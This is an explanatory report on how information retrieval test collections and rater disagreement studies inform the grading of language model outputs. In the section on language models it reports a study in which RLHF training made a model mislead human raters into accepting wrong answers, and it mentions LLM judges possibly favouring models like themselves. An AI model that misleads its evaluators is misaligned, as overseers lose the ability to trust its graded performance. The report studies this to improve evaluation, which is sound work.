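# Lessons from information retrieval evaluation for judging language model outputs

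## How are search engines tested, and how are language models graded?

Information retrieval (IR) is the study of systems that find documents or passages answering a person's request, such as web search engines and the older library catalogues and patent databases. Sanderson (2010) points out in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that nobody can confidently predict how accurate such a system will be, because requests are short and vague and words have several meanings. The field therefore relies on experiments, and since the 1960s its main tool has been the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of requests, and judgments of which documents answer which request.

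Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers, while search engines find them. Like people who evaluate search engines, the makers and buyers of LLMs need to know which of two systems is better, have far more output than anyone can read, and depend on raters who cost money and disagree. Much of how they handle these problems has a counterpart in IR, and some of it was taken directly from IR.

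### The Cranfield experiments

The method began with Cyril Cleverdon, who in the 1950s ran the library of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England. Librarians were then arguing, with little data on any side, over how to index the many technical reports left by the war. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) recalls one early attempt to gather evidence. Two groups each indexed about 15,000 documents, searched them, and met to compare results. They could not agree on which documents were relevant, and at the end of the second day they were "still arguing about the meaning of the first search question".

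Cleverdon's first project, which started in 1958, avoided the problem by not using relevance judgments. The team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers under four rival schemes and searched them with 1,200 questions, each based on one known paper. A search succeeded if it found that paper, and the four schemes succeeded in 74 to 82 percent of searches. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, reports that critics found the questions unrealistic, thought finding one source paper was a poor test, and objected that the score ignored how many irrelevant papers were retrieved with it.

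For the second project, Cleverdon wanted every document judged for relevance to every question, and he accepted a small collection to make this possible. The team wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers. Each stated the problem behind their paper as a question and graded the paper's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to it. Those references became the collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, roughly 390,000 pairs, and sent the promising ones to the question's author, who made the final decision. (The version of the collection used later has fewer questions. Sanderson's survey gives 221 in one place and 225 in another.) Nobody tried to get several judges to agree on a question. Robertson records that people argued about how complete the judgments were.

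Cleverdon's team compared 29 ways of describing a document, from single words to elaborate controlled vocabularies. To the experts' embarrassment, single words taken from the documents themselves were among the best. Merging word forms or true synonyms helped slightly, but most of the more complex methods made retrieval worse.

### TREC and pooling

By 1990 the available collections looked too small to persuade anyone who ran a commercial search service. In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked the standards agency NIST to build a large one, and NIST offered to organise a workshop around it as well (Voorhees, 2007, *TREC*). This became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a shared evaluation that has run every year since 1992. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

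A standard TREC collection has at least 800,000 documents and 50 topics, TREC's word for requests. Judging every document-topic pair, as Cranfield did, would take at least 40 million judgments. *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (Soboroff, 2010) puts the practical limit for complete judging at ten or twenty thousand documents. Judging a random sample would not work either, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of any reasonable size would contain next to none. TREC instead uses the competing systems' results to select the documents that raters read.

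A rater at NIST, usually a retired intelligence analyst, begins the cycle by making up a topic. In the classic format, a topic has a number, a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative defining what counts as an answer. Topic 200, for example, concerns the effect of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry, and its narrative defines the industry to include textile research as well as manufacture. The rater tries the topic on the collection and drops it if the collection has too many or too few relevant documents.

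Participating groups then send back runs. A run is one system's complete output for all topics, with up to 1,000 ranked documents per topic in the classic task. NIST takes the top of each selected run, traditionally the first 100 documents, then merges them and removes duplicates to form the pool. Where possible, the rater who wrote the topic reads the whole pool and labels each document. Sanderson notes that the documents are sorted by identifier so that a system's ranking cannot sway the rater. In the early years the labels were yes or no, and a document counted as relevant if any part of it was, however small, but most raters now use grades.

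Evaluators treat every document outside the pool as not relevant. This is not strictly true, and a good system can score too low if it finds relevant documents that nobody pooled (pool bias). But once the judgments exist, anyone can score a new system on the same collection in an afternoon. This reuse justifies the labour of judging, which Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates at about six contractors for two to four weeks in a typical TREC task.

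### Precision, recall and nDCG

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Suppose a collection holds exactly three relevant documents for a topic, which a rater has graded 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. A system returns four documents with grades 1, 3, 0 and 2, from the top down. Over the top two, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3. Over all four, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3. A longer list usually raises recall and lowers precision, because it includes more of the relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones.

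Neither measure registers that the best document should have come first. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed a family of scores that do, and one of them, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), is now a standard. It adds up the grades, dividing each by the logarithm of its rank because a user is less likely to get that far down the list:

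$$\mathrm{DCG} = rel_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2 i}$$

Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a score from 0 to 1. For the four documents above:

| Rank | Grade | Divisor | Gain | Ideal grade | Ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
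| Sum | | | 5.00 | | 5.63 |

The nDCG is 5.00/5.63, or 0.89. This is rather generous because the original formula uses the same divisor for ranks 1 and 2, so putting a weak document first and the best one second does not lower the score. Sanderson also gives a later version, likewise called nDCG, that replaces each grade with $2^{rel}-1$ and divides by the logarithm of one plus the rank. Under that version, the same list scores 0.71.

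The score also depends on which documents the raters know about. If someone found a fifth document of grade 3 that the system had missed, the ideal sum over four ranks would rise to 7.76 and the original nDCG would fall to 0.64, even though the list had not changed. To score a whole run, evaluators average over the topics, weighting each equally.

### Kendall's tau

IR researchers often want to know whether a change to the test, such as new raters, fewer judgments or a different measure, affects how systems rank. They score the same systems both ways and use Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agree. *Don't Pass@k*, a 2025 paper on scoring language models, calls a pair of systems concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead and discordant if they do not, and treats ties separately. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs,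 divided by the total number of pairs.

If one set of raters ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Where systems can tie, researchers use a variant called tau-b, which reduces the divisor to allow for the tied pairs.

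*NormasTCU* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, follows a rule of thumb from Ellen Voorhees, who long led retrieval evaluation at NIST: two rankings are practically equivalent if tau is 0.9 or more, and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. The rule only makes sense with a fair number of systems. With four, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and no value in between is possible. With fifty systems there are 1,225 pairs, and 61 of them can be ordered differently in the two rankings at a tau of about 0.9. Those 61 may include the top two systems, the pair people care about most, because tau gives a swap there the same weight as a swap at the bottom.

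### How people grade language models

Grading a model takes the least work when there is an answer key. A set of mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions comes with its correct answers, a program checks each response, and the score is the share the model got right. In one task at TREC 2025, for example, systems answered questions about short videos by picking one of four options. Since a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, evaluators now often ask it several times. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) records a one or a zero for each model, question and attempt, and in its simplest method ranks the models by their average.

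A summary or a piece of legal advice has no answer key, so somebody has to read it. A human rater may give the whole response one mark, or mark its accuracy and completeness separately. In TREC 2025's multilingual report task, systems used news articles in four languages to write reports with citations. Bilingual raters checked whether each cited article supported its sentence, and then others matched the report against a list of facts it should contain. The organisers received 61 runs, and Soboroff and Awad remark that the judging takes quite a while.

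Marks have a well-known weakness, which is that one rater's 4 is another's 3. Many evaluators prefer to show people two responses and ask which is better. The public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena does this on a large scale: visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. To turn such votes into a single table, evaluators commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system *i* a strength $s_i$ and supposes that

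$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and nobody has compared either with anything else, the odds are 3 to 1 and the strengths differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Leaderboards often convert this to the chess rating scale, where the same gap is 191 points.

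The model can also predict results for systems that were never compared directly. If B in turn beats C by 2 to 1, the model puts A's odds against C at 6 to 1, a win rate of 86 percent. But voters who prefer A to B for clear prose, and B to C, might still prefer C to A for working code, and one number per system cannot represent that cycle. The strengths are also relative, since adding 10 to every one of them changes no prediction, so a Bradley–Terry score alone doesn't show whether a system is any good.

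Another approach is to grade outputs against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that are often weighted. The grader judges each criterion separately. *LexRubric* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended legal tasks, with each criterion covering one small requirement. Its grader is an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person.

LLM judges can take over almost any of these jobs, including scoring a response, choosing between two, or applying a rubric. Their instructions are often simple. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) gives each of ten models a prompt that describes the task, names the quality to assess (such as completeness) and specifies the format of the score. It then uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the models' scores correlate with those of human experts. Testing the grading method itself in this way is called meta-evaluation.

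Search evaluation now uses LLM judges too. UMBRELA has a language model grade passages from 0 to 3, as human raters do. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) ranks search systems by nDCG, once with human grades and once with the model's, and compares the two leaderboards by tau. It separately counts how often the human and model agree on a passage, since a judge could do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

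### Setting one practice beside the other

The parts correspond fairly well:

| Testing a search engine | Grading a language model |
|---|---|
| Topic | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Run | One model's responses to all prompts |
| Relevance judgment | Mark, vote or verdict on a rubric item |
| Rater | Human rater or LLM judge |
| Systems ranked by average score | Leaderboard |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. In a search test, the documents exist before any system runs. A rater labels a document for a topic, and that label stays valid whichever system later retrieves the document. A language model writes its response when prompted, so there is no closed set of possible responses and no total number of good ones to use as the denominator for recall. Graders who want something like recall have to invent a denominator, usually a list of facts that a good answer would contain.

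Different search systems also often retrieve the same documents. Soboroff reports that in TREC's 1999 collection, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document and 3 retrieved each nonrelevant one. One judgment could therefore be used to score many systems, and probably later ones too. Two language models, however, hardly ever write the same paragraph. According to Soboroff and Awad, TREC's current methods for grading generated text don't produce reusable collections because nobody can match a new response to one that a rater has already read. Answer keys avoid this problem because the same final number or option letter recurs however a model arrived at it, which largely explains why they are so cheap to use.

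TREC raters are more independent of the systems they evaluate than LLM judges are. A TREC rater invents the topic, reads documents without seeing which systems ranked them or where, and has no part in any competing system. An LLM judge is the same kind of system as those it grades, and is sometimes closely related to them. Soboroff (2024) argues that deciding whether a document is relevant and retrieving relevant documents are the same problem, so labels from a model measure how closely other systems resemble that model. No system can score higher than the model that produced the labels, even if it is better.

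Prompts can also depend on particular models. For a TREC 2025 task on choosing among language models, raters rewrote each question until three current models all failed to answer it satisfactorily. This produces hard questions, but it presumably puts any later model that resembles those three at a disadvantage.

Finally, the search tests were only ever meant for comparing systems. Voorhees says in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, that the absolute value of a score is not meaningful and that comparing scores from one year's TREC collection with scores from the next year's is invalid. To find out whether search had improved over TREC's first eight years, the team behind the SMART system had to keep a frozen copy of each year's version and run all eight on all eight collections. The latest version scored about twice as high as the earliest. Language model developers seldom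 do this, and their customers tend to want an absolute judgment of whether a model is good enough for a particular job. An accuracy of 80 percent doesn't settle that, because it holds for one set of questions, one way of asking them and one way of marking the answers, and changing any of the three can change the score.

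## Does it matter that raters disagree?

Almost every score described so far depends on a rater's opinion of a document or an answer, and raters disagree. Early critics of search experiments argued that if another rater would have labelled the documents differently, the results might reflect the rater more than the systems. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, adds that reports of such experiments often give little detail about who decided what was relevant, and how.

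The critics were right that raters disagree a lot, but mostly wrong that this makes comparisons between systems unreliable. Disagreement does make comparisons unreliable under some conditions, and these are more common when grading language models than when testing search engines.

### Judging TREC's documents again

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the objection on TREC collections. For the collection from TREC's fourth year, TREC-4, the person who wrote each topic had already judged its pool. Two more NIST raters then judged it independently. NIST's slide on the design, *Experiment 1*, lists 14 raters in all. If a pool held more than 200 relevant or 200 nonrelevant documents, the new raters read a random 200 of that kind. Voorhees dropped one topic because a new rater found nothing relevant to it, which left 48.

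Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both raters accepted divided by the number that at least one of them accepted. If two raters each accept ten documents and have six in common, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The actual overlap with the topic's author was 0.42 for one set of new raters and 0.49 for the other.

Each topic has three sets of labels, so picking one rater per topic gives $3^{48}$ possible full sets of judgments. Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 runs under different combinations and compared the rankings. The mean tau was 0.938. The 33 systems that searched the full collection form 528 pairs, and at that tau about 16 pairs change order. Absolute scores did change with the rater, which is one reason Voorhees gives for ignoring them. NIST's *Consistency*, another slide, reports similar results with other queries, measures and kinds of rater.

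TREC-6 provided a harsher test because the second set of labels came from outside NIST, from a University of Waterloo team that had labelled documents while searching for good ones to put in its own run. Overlap with the official raters was only 0.33, yet the average tau was about 0.9. NIST later had three raters judge systems' answers to questions, which is closer to grading a chatbot. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings that each used one rater per question. Settling the raters' disagreements hardly changed the order of the systems, since the mean tau between these single-rater rankings and one based on NIST's adjudicated labels was 0.956.

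If anything, Voorhees understated how much the raters disagreed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the new TREC-4 raters read 91 percent of the documents first marked relevant but only 14 percent of the rest. They therefore never saw most of the documents that only they would have accepted. Extrapolating to the whole pool lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35.

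### Why the rankings survive

Suppose a share $p$ of a system's outputs is truly good. A rater wrongly rejects a share $m$ of the good outputs and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the bad ones. The share that the rater records as good is

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-m-f)\,p$$

If the rater makes errors at the same rates for systems A and B, the stray $f$ cancels when we subtract:

$$q_A - q_B = (1-m-f)\,(p_A - p_B)$$

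So the gap shrinks, but keeps its sign as long as $m + f < 1$, meaning the rater does better than guessing. The middle column below shows the result for $m = f = 0.2$. In the last column, the rater accepts more of system B's bad outputs (30 percent).

| | True share | Same errors for both | $f$ = 0.3 for B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| System B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.575 |
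| A's lead | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.015 |

The two kinds of error call for different remedies. Equal errors mean that an evaluator needs more outputs, nearly three times as many to detect a gap of 0.03 as one of 0.05. Unequal errors can give the wrong winner, even when the difference is small. B overtakes A once the rater accepts about 27 percent of B's bad outputs instead of 20. Collecting more ratings of the same sort only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem either, because raters who are all misled by the same thing agree with one another.

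If we treat the topic's author as correct, the TREC-4 figures in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* put the first new rater's $m$ at about 0.49 and $f$ at about 0.05. That rater rejected about half of the relevant documents. The factor $1-m-f$ is 0.46, so equal errors of this size would shrink true gaps by more than half but would not reverse them.

TREC's procedure also spreads rater errors fairly evenly across systems. One rater labels a topic's whole pool without knowing which system retrieved each document, so a strict rater is strict with every system, and systems that retrieve the same document all gain or lose by the same label. Averaging over 50 topics then reduces the effect of any one rater's peculiarities.

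The direction of the errors matters too. Carterette and Soboroff simulated careless raters in 2010. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, "conservative" raters, who accept too little, left the system rankings stable, while "liberal" raters, who accept too much, disrupted them. A likely reason is that relevant documents are rare. In TREC-4, about 8 percent of the pool was relevant. A rater who wrongly accepts even 5 percent of the remainder adds more than half as many false relevant documents as there are true ones, and which systems retrieved them is largely a matter of luck. A rater who only misses relevant documents, even half of them, adds no false ones.

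The equal-error assumption isn't literally true, even at TREC. The 2012 paper found that the chance of a second rater overturning a label depends strongly on how highly the systems had ranked the document. In simulations where raters' errors followed that pattern, system rankings were less stable than when the errors were spread evenly. In a TREC legal search task where teams put much human work into their runs, correcting the raters' mistakes changed the relative scores a great deal.

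### Does the rater need to be an expert?

The person who wrote a topic knows what they wanted, but such people are scarce. Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three classes of raters to see how well others can replace topic writers. Gold raters are experts in the task who also wrote the topics, silver raters are experts who did not write them, and bronze raters are neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the three classes was low on a collection for enterprise search, which is search within an organisation.

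System scores and rankings differed between the classes by small but consistent amounts, which is worrying because consistent differences don't average out. The researchers concluded that bronze raters might be able to stand in for experts, "with some caution regarding relative system performance", but that gold raters were preferable. Sakai, Tao and colleagues were more pessimistic about the same experiment in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, taking it as a sign that bronze raters may be a poor substitute because they don't know the task or the topic.

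Sakai and colleagues wrote the topics for a web search collection and acted as its gold raters. Two bronze raters from different institutions also judged each of the 10,333 topic-document pairs, and they accepted more documents than the gold raters did. When the gold raters went back to documents that they had rejected and the bronze raters had accepted, they changed their minds about almost half. Sakai and colleagues also came to think that the bronze raters' motivation and training might matter more than whether a rater was gold or bronze.

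Good procedure can make up for some lack of expertise. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Kutlu and colleagues had crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) rejudge 4,991 pairs from a TREC web collection and give a reason for each judgment. The systems ranked in much the same order under the workers' labels as under the official ones. Errors by NIST's raters, as well as by the crowd, were among the leading causes of the individual disagreements that the experimenters examined.

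### Raters who contradict themselves

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, but it is harder to justify one rater giving the same document two different labels. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson noticed in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011) that TREC's pools could already be used to test for this. News agencies reissue stories and websites copy one another, so raters had often judged near-identical documents for the same topic.

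Scholer and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the rater had accepted at least one of the two documents. Raters contradicted themselves in 15 to 19 percent of these pairs when the labels were yes or no, and in up to 24 percent when there were three grades. On the graded collections, most contradictions were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". The rates also varied widely by topic. In the two web collections, about a quarter of the topics they could test had significantly more contradictions than chance variation would explain, with rates of 36 percent or higher.

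These inconsistencies were partly systematic. In the TREC-6 collection, an average of 133 other documents separated the two members of an inconsistent pair, against 32 for a consistent pair. Raters seem to forget their criteria or change them as they read. They also tend to repeat their previous judgment. Among inconsistent pairs in one web collection, raters were more likely to judge the second document relevant if they had judged the document just before it relevant. When raters instead searched for relevant documents and judged them as they went, the rate of inconsistency fell from 16 to 8 percent. Similar documents probably came up close together, so raters could remember what they had decided.

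Scholer and colleagues then split each topic's relevant documents into those the rater had judged early and those judged late, and ranked the systems with each half. Tau between the two rankings was 0.40 to 0.70, far below Voorhees's figures. For TREC-8, only three systems were in the top ten of both rankings. Some of the drop comes from having half as many relevant documents, but random halves produced rankings that agreed more. For the 2006 collection, random halves gave taus of 0.76 to 0.95, while the early and late halves gave 0.61.

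We can't attribute all of this to tired raters, because sorting by identifier in the older collections groups the documents by newspaper, so the early and late halves also contain different sources. In two of the eight collections, the split by time was little or no worse than a random one. Still, an evaluator can avoid the problem with little effort by shuffling the items and repeating a few to measure how often each rater contradicts themselves.

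### A modern collection, judged again

Voorhees's raters had long topic descriptions and made yes-or-no decisions about news articles. In many newer collections, raters see only a query and grade short passages on a four-point scale. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on one of the most heavily used of these collections, from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. It has 43 queries from Bing's logs. Eight retrieval researchers, two to a query, regraded every passage that the official raters had judged at least related to the query, along with a sample of the rest.

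The new raters' overlap with the official grades was only about 0.15. When Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to two, it rose to about 0.46, in line with the older studies, which means that much of the extra disagreement was about degrees of relevance. The new raters agreed more with each other than with the official raters, with overlaps of 0.71 to 0.89 on two grades. But overlap does not correct for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa does, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the new raters' kappa with one another was only 0.34 to 0.47.

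Some of the disagreement came from the queries. In a pilot, raters could not tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" was about the phrase or the film. For a query on types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) from cerebral palsy, one rater imagined someone with an affected sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rater, who rejected nearly everything, imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions.

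Even so, the ranking of systems changed little. Tau was 0.90 when Parry and colleagues mixed official and new raters, as Voorhees had done, and 0.88 when they combined only new raters. These values are at or just below the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for treating rankings as equivalent in practice.

The exceptions were systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, which changed rank more than the others. Some swapped places with other neural systems even when the difference in nDCG was large. Rankers that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, fell significantly under the new labels.

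Parry and colleagues had suspected that years of tuning on one collection would fit systems to its official raters' opinions, and these falls are consistent with that. But the evidence is mixed. The GPT-4o rankers were steadier when they started from better results, which suggests that the order of the passages they receive affects their rankings. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate a large one, often rose.

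Parry and colleagues also tested how well a person would do as a search engine. They ranked each query's passages by the new raters' grades and scored that ranking against the official labels. When they averaged the two raters' grades, the ranking had an nDCG of 0.81 over the top ten results, while the best systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. They argue that a score above roughly 0.81 may mean only that a system has learned the official raters' preferences. This limit applies to the top of the list, since the human rankings still had much higher recall than the systems over the first hundred results, at 0.86 against 0.67.

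Retrieval research offers a precedent for treating such a ceiling with care. Voorhees put the "practical upper bound" for retrieval at 65 percent precision with 65 percent recall, because that is how well people agree with one another. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, note that the literature reports considerably higher figures for software that helps reviewers find documents. That software learns from a reviewer's decisions. If the same reviewer's labels then decide the score, the software can beat a second person simply by matching the first reviewer's judgments more closely. A law firm may want software that does this, but it is probably not what someone choosing a search engine for the public needs.

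### When language models write the outputs

People who rate language models seem to disagree about as much as people who rate search results. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73 percent of the time. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46, near the top of the range for Parry's new raters.

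The error model gives an idea of the damage. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and every rater independently gets a share $e$ of them wrong. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

and $e$ is about 0.16. Here the shrinking factor is $1-2e$, or about 0.68. A model that deserves to win 60 percent of its comparisons would get about 57 percent. That is a nuisance, but more prompts can make up for it.

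Unequal errors are the bigger danger, because one language model's bad answers can be more convincing than another's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers from a model before and after it was trained on human feedback (RLHF). The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percent on questions about a long text and by 18 percent on programming problems. This is the case in the last column of the table above, and a leaderboard that relied on such raters could rank the trained model above a better one.

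Language model evaluations also lack some of TREC's protection against rater disagreement, because two models rarely produce the same response and so rarely share a label. If one group of raters marks model A in March and another marks model B in June, any difference in strictness between the groups affects the comparison. The remedy is to follow TREC's practice within a topic and have the same rater judge every model's response to a prompt, with the model names hidden and the responses in random order.

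Ordinary raters are good enough if they can recognise a bad answer. Chatbot Arena compared its anonymous voters with graduate students who looked facts up. Voters and students agreed on 72 to 83 percent of comparisons, and students agreed with one another on 79 to 90 percent. This is reassuring for everyday prompts but much weaker evidence for medicine or law, where a fluent wrong answer might fool nearly every voter but very few specialists. An evaluator with a small budget could have specialists recheck a sample of the answers that ordinary raters accepted from each model. If the rate of wrongly accepted answers is similar for every model, the ordinary raters' judgments are good enough to rank the models.

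When language models do the rating, evaluators also have to ask how closely those judges agree with people and whether they favour models like themselves. Such favouritism would be another error that affects some systems more than others.

### Marks or preferences?

One way to get more agreement is to ask an easier question. In *Here or There* (2008), Ben Carterette and three colleagues asked raters which of two documents was more relevant instead of having them grade each one separately. The raters found this easier and agreed with one another more often.

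A rater who assigns grades must decide where one category ends and the next begins, and keep that boundary in the same place for hours. Parry's raters had trouble saying what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one, and Scholer and colleagues found that raters mostly contradicted themselves at the boundary between nonrelevant and partially relevant. A rater who compares two outputs doesn't need a boundary, and the rater's strictness doesn't matter because it applies to both outputs.

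The rater's knowledge still matters as much in a side-by-side comparison. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment at Google in which Chouldechova and Mease showed people two pages of search results side by side. People who had issued the query themselves chose the better page more reliably than others did. Raters can also still be misled by convincing wrong answers, and a side-by-side comparison might make this worse by putting a confident wrong answer next to a hesitant correct one.

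Some of the apparent gain in agreement also comes from giving raters fewer options. Two people who pick at random between two responses agree half the time, but with four equally common grades they agree only a quarter of the time. A fair comparison of the methods has to correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. Preferences can also require many more judgments. Grading 100 documents takes 100 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. An evaluator can skip many pairs by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

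Preferences also don't show whether either response was good. For language models, a reasonable compromise is to ask raters which response they prefer and then whether they would accept it. The second question again requires raters to draw a boundary, but only the one between acceptable and unacceptable.

### Disagreement worth keeping

For some prompts, raters can disagree without either of them making an error, although this report has so far treated disagreement as error. Both readers of the dysarthria query were reasonable, and an average of their grades would not describe what either of them needed.

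Model A can win 60 percent of the votes against model B for different reasons. Suppose A writes short answers and B writes full ones. If 60 percent of users like short answers and 40 percent like full ones, the developer should offer both styles or find out which one a user wants. If instead everyone has the same slight preference for A and votes for it 60 percent of the time, more or less at random, then A is just a little better.

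Repeating items, as in Scholer's experiment, can show whether raters disagree because they vote at random or because they have settled tastes. Raters who vote at random with 60–40 odds will contradict themselves on 48 percent of repeats, while raters with settled tastes will hardly ever do so. If raters disagree with each other but each stays consistent, the disagreement is information about the raters.

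Disagreement seems to be common in ratings of language models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and colleagues looked at why raters disagreed in existing collections of human preferences. Some disagreements came from errors, but others came from prompts that left the task open, different tastes in style, or different views on whether the model should have refused. Most of the disagreement did not fit the usual assumption that it is noise.

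When raters disagree because the prompt is unclear, the obvious remedy is to write down what the person asking wants, as TREC's narratives do. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In 2008 Kinney and colleagues found that "intent statements" written by experts improved the judgments of non-experts. But Scholer and colleagues found that raters contradicted themselves only slightly less often on topics with very long descriptions, 13 percent against 15. When Parry and colleagues gave raters fixed narratives for three queries, agreement still seemed to depend mainly on how ambiguous the query was. A narrative also limits the test to one meaning of a question, so it leaves out people who mean something else by it, even if they are half of those who type it.

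For questions of fact, a rater who disagrees with a well-checked answer is wrong, and outvoting or correcting that rater does no harm. As Sakai's gold raters discovered, it is worth checking first who made the mistake. For questions of taste, or of what a model should say about abortion or a border dispute, there may be no gold rater who can settle the disagreement. An evaluator can then rank the systems separately under each group's judgments, as Voorhees did. If the rankings agree, averaging the groups does little harm. If they don't, the evaluator should publish each group's ranking, because the average depends on how many people from each group took part. A hospital that wants a model for its nurses learns little from an overall ranking if nurses made up 5 percent of the raters.

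## What happens to good outputs that nobody judged?

Nobody reads most of the documents in a large test collection, so a search engine gets no credit for finding a good document that nobody judged.

Treating unjudged documents as irrelevant did little harm to comparisons between systems in TREC's early collections. It did more harm when collections grew and judging budgets did not. Marking a language model's answers against a fixed key relies on much the same assumption, that any answer missing from the key is wrong.

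### How a newcomer loses points

Suppose systems A, B and C each return three documents for one topic, and the evaluators pool all of them. The nine results contain five different documents, d1 to d5. A rater reads these five and judges d1, d2 and d5 relevant. Later somebody builds system D, which returns d6, d1 and d2. Document d6 is relevant, but no earlier system returned it, so no rater has read it.

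Most of the studies below score systems by average precision. The evaluator takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document that a system returns, then divides the sum of these precisions by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. System A has relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2, where precision is 1, so it scores (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Under the existing labels, D has relevant documents at ranks 2 and 3 and scores (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39. Mean average precision (MAP) averages a system's scores over all topics.

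| System | Results, in order | Score with d6 unjudged | Score once a rater accepts d6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1, d2, d3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | d2, d4, d1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | d3, d5, d1 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| D | d6, d1, d2 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

One missing judgment makes the best system tie for last place. Adding that judgment raises the number of known relevant documents from three to four, which lowers the scores of A, B and C by a quarter each and leaves their order unchanged. Missing judgments are mainly a problem when comparing a system that contributed to the pool with one that did not.

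### Zobel's test

Nobody could read half a million documents per topic to find what TREC's pools had missed, so Justin Zobel used the existing judgments to estimate how much the omissions affected scores. His test takes a run that contributed to the pool, removes from the judgments the relevant documents that only that run found, and scores it again. The new score is what the run would have received if it had not contributed to the pool. In the example, only C found d5, and without d5 its score drops from 0.39 to 0.17.

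The drops were small on real collections. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) gives Zobel's averages as 0.5 percent for TREC-5 and 2.2 percent for TREC-3. A change of raters can move scores by that much, so researchers considered the collections fair to new systems. A stricter version of the test deletes everything that only one research group found, because a group's runs tend to resemble each other. The average drop was then 0.8 percent for TREC-8, but 6 to 8 percent for some collections that tested searching across languages, where few groups had taken part.

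Zobel (1998) concluded in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* that TREC's comparisons between systems were reliable but that its recall figures were too high, because raters had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. In the example, A's recall is 2/3 according to the original labels, but its true recall is 2/4. Someone choosing between two search engines can ignore this error because it affects both, but it matters to a lawyer who must certify that a search found 90 percent of the relevant files.

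The test can only simulate new systems that resemble some run already in the pool. If all the pooled runs use the same method, they find the same documents, so deleting the documents that only one run found changes almost nothing. The result then looks reassuring even if a different kind of system would be scored very unfairly.

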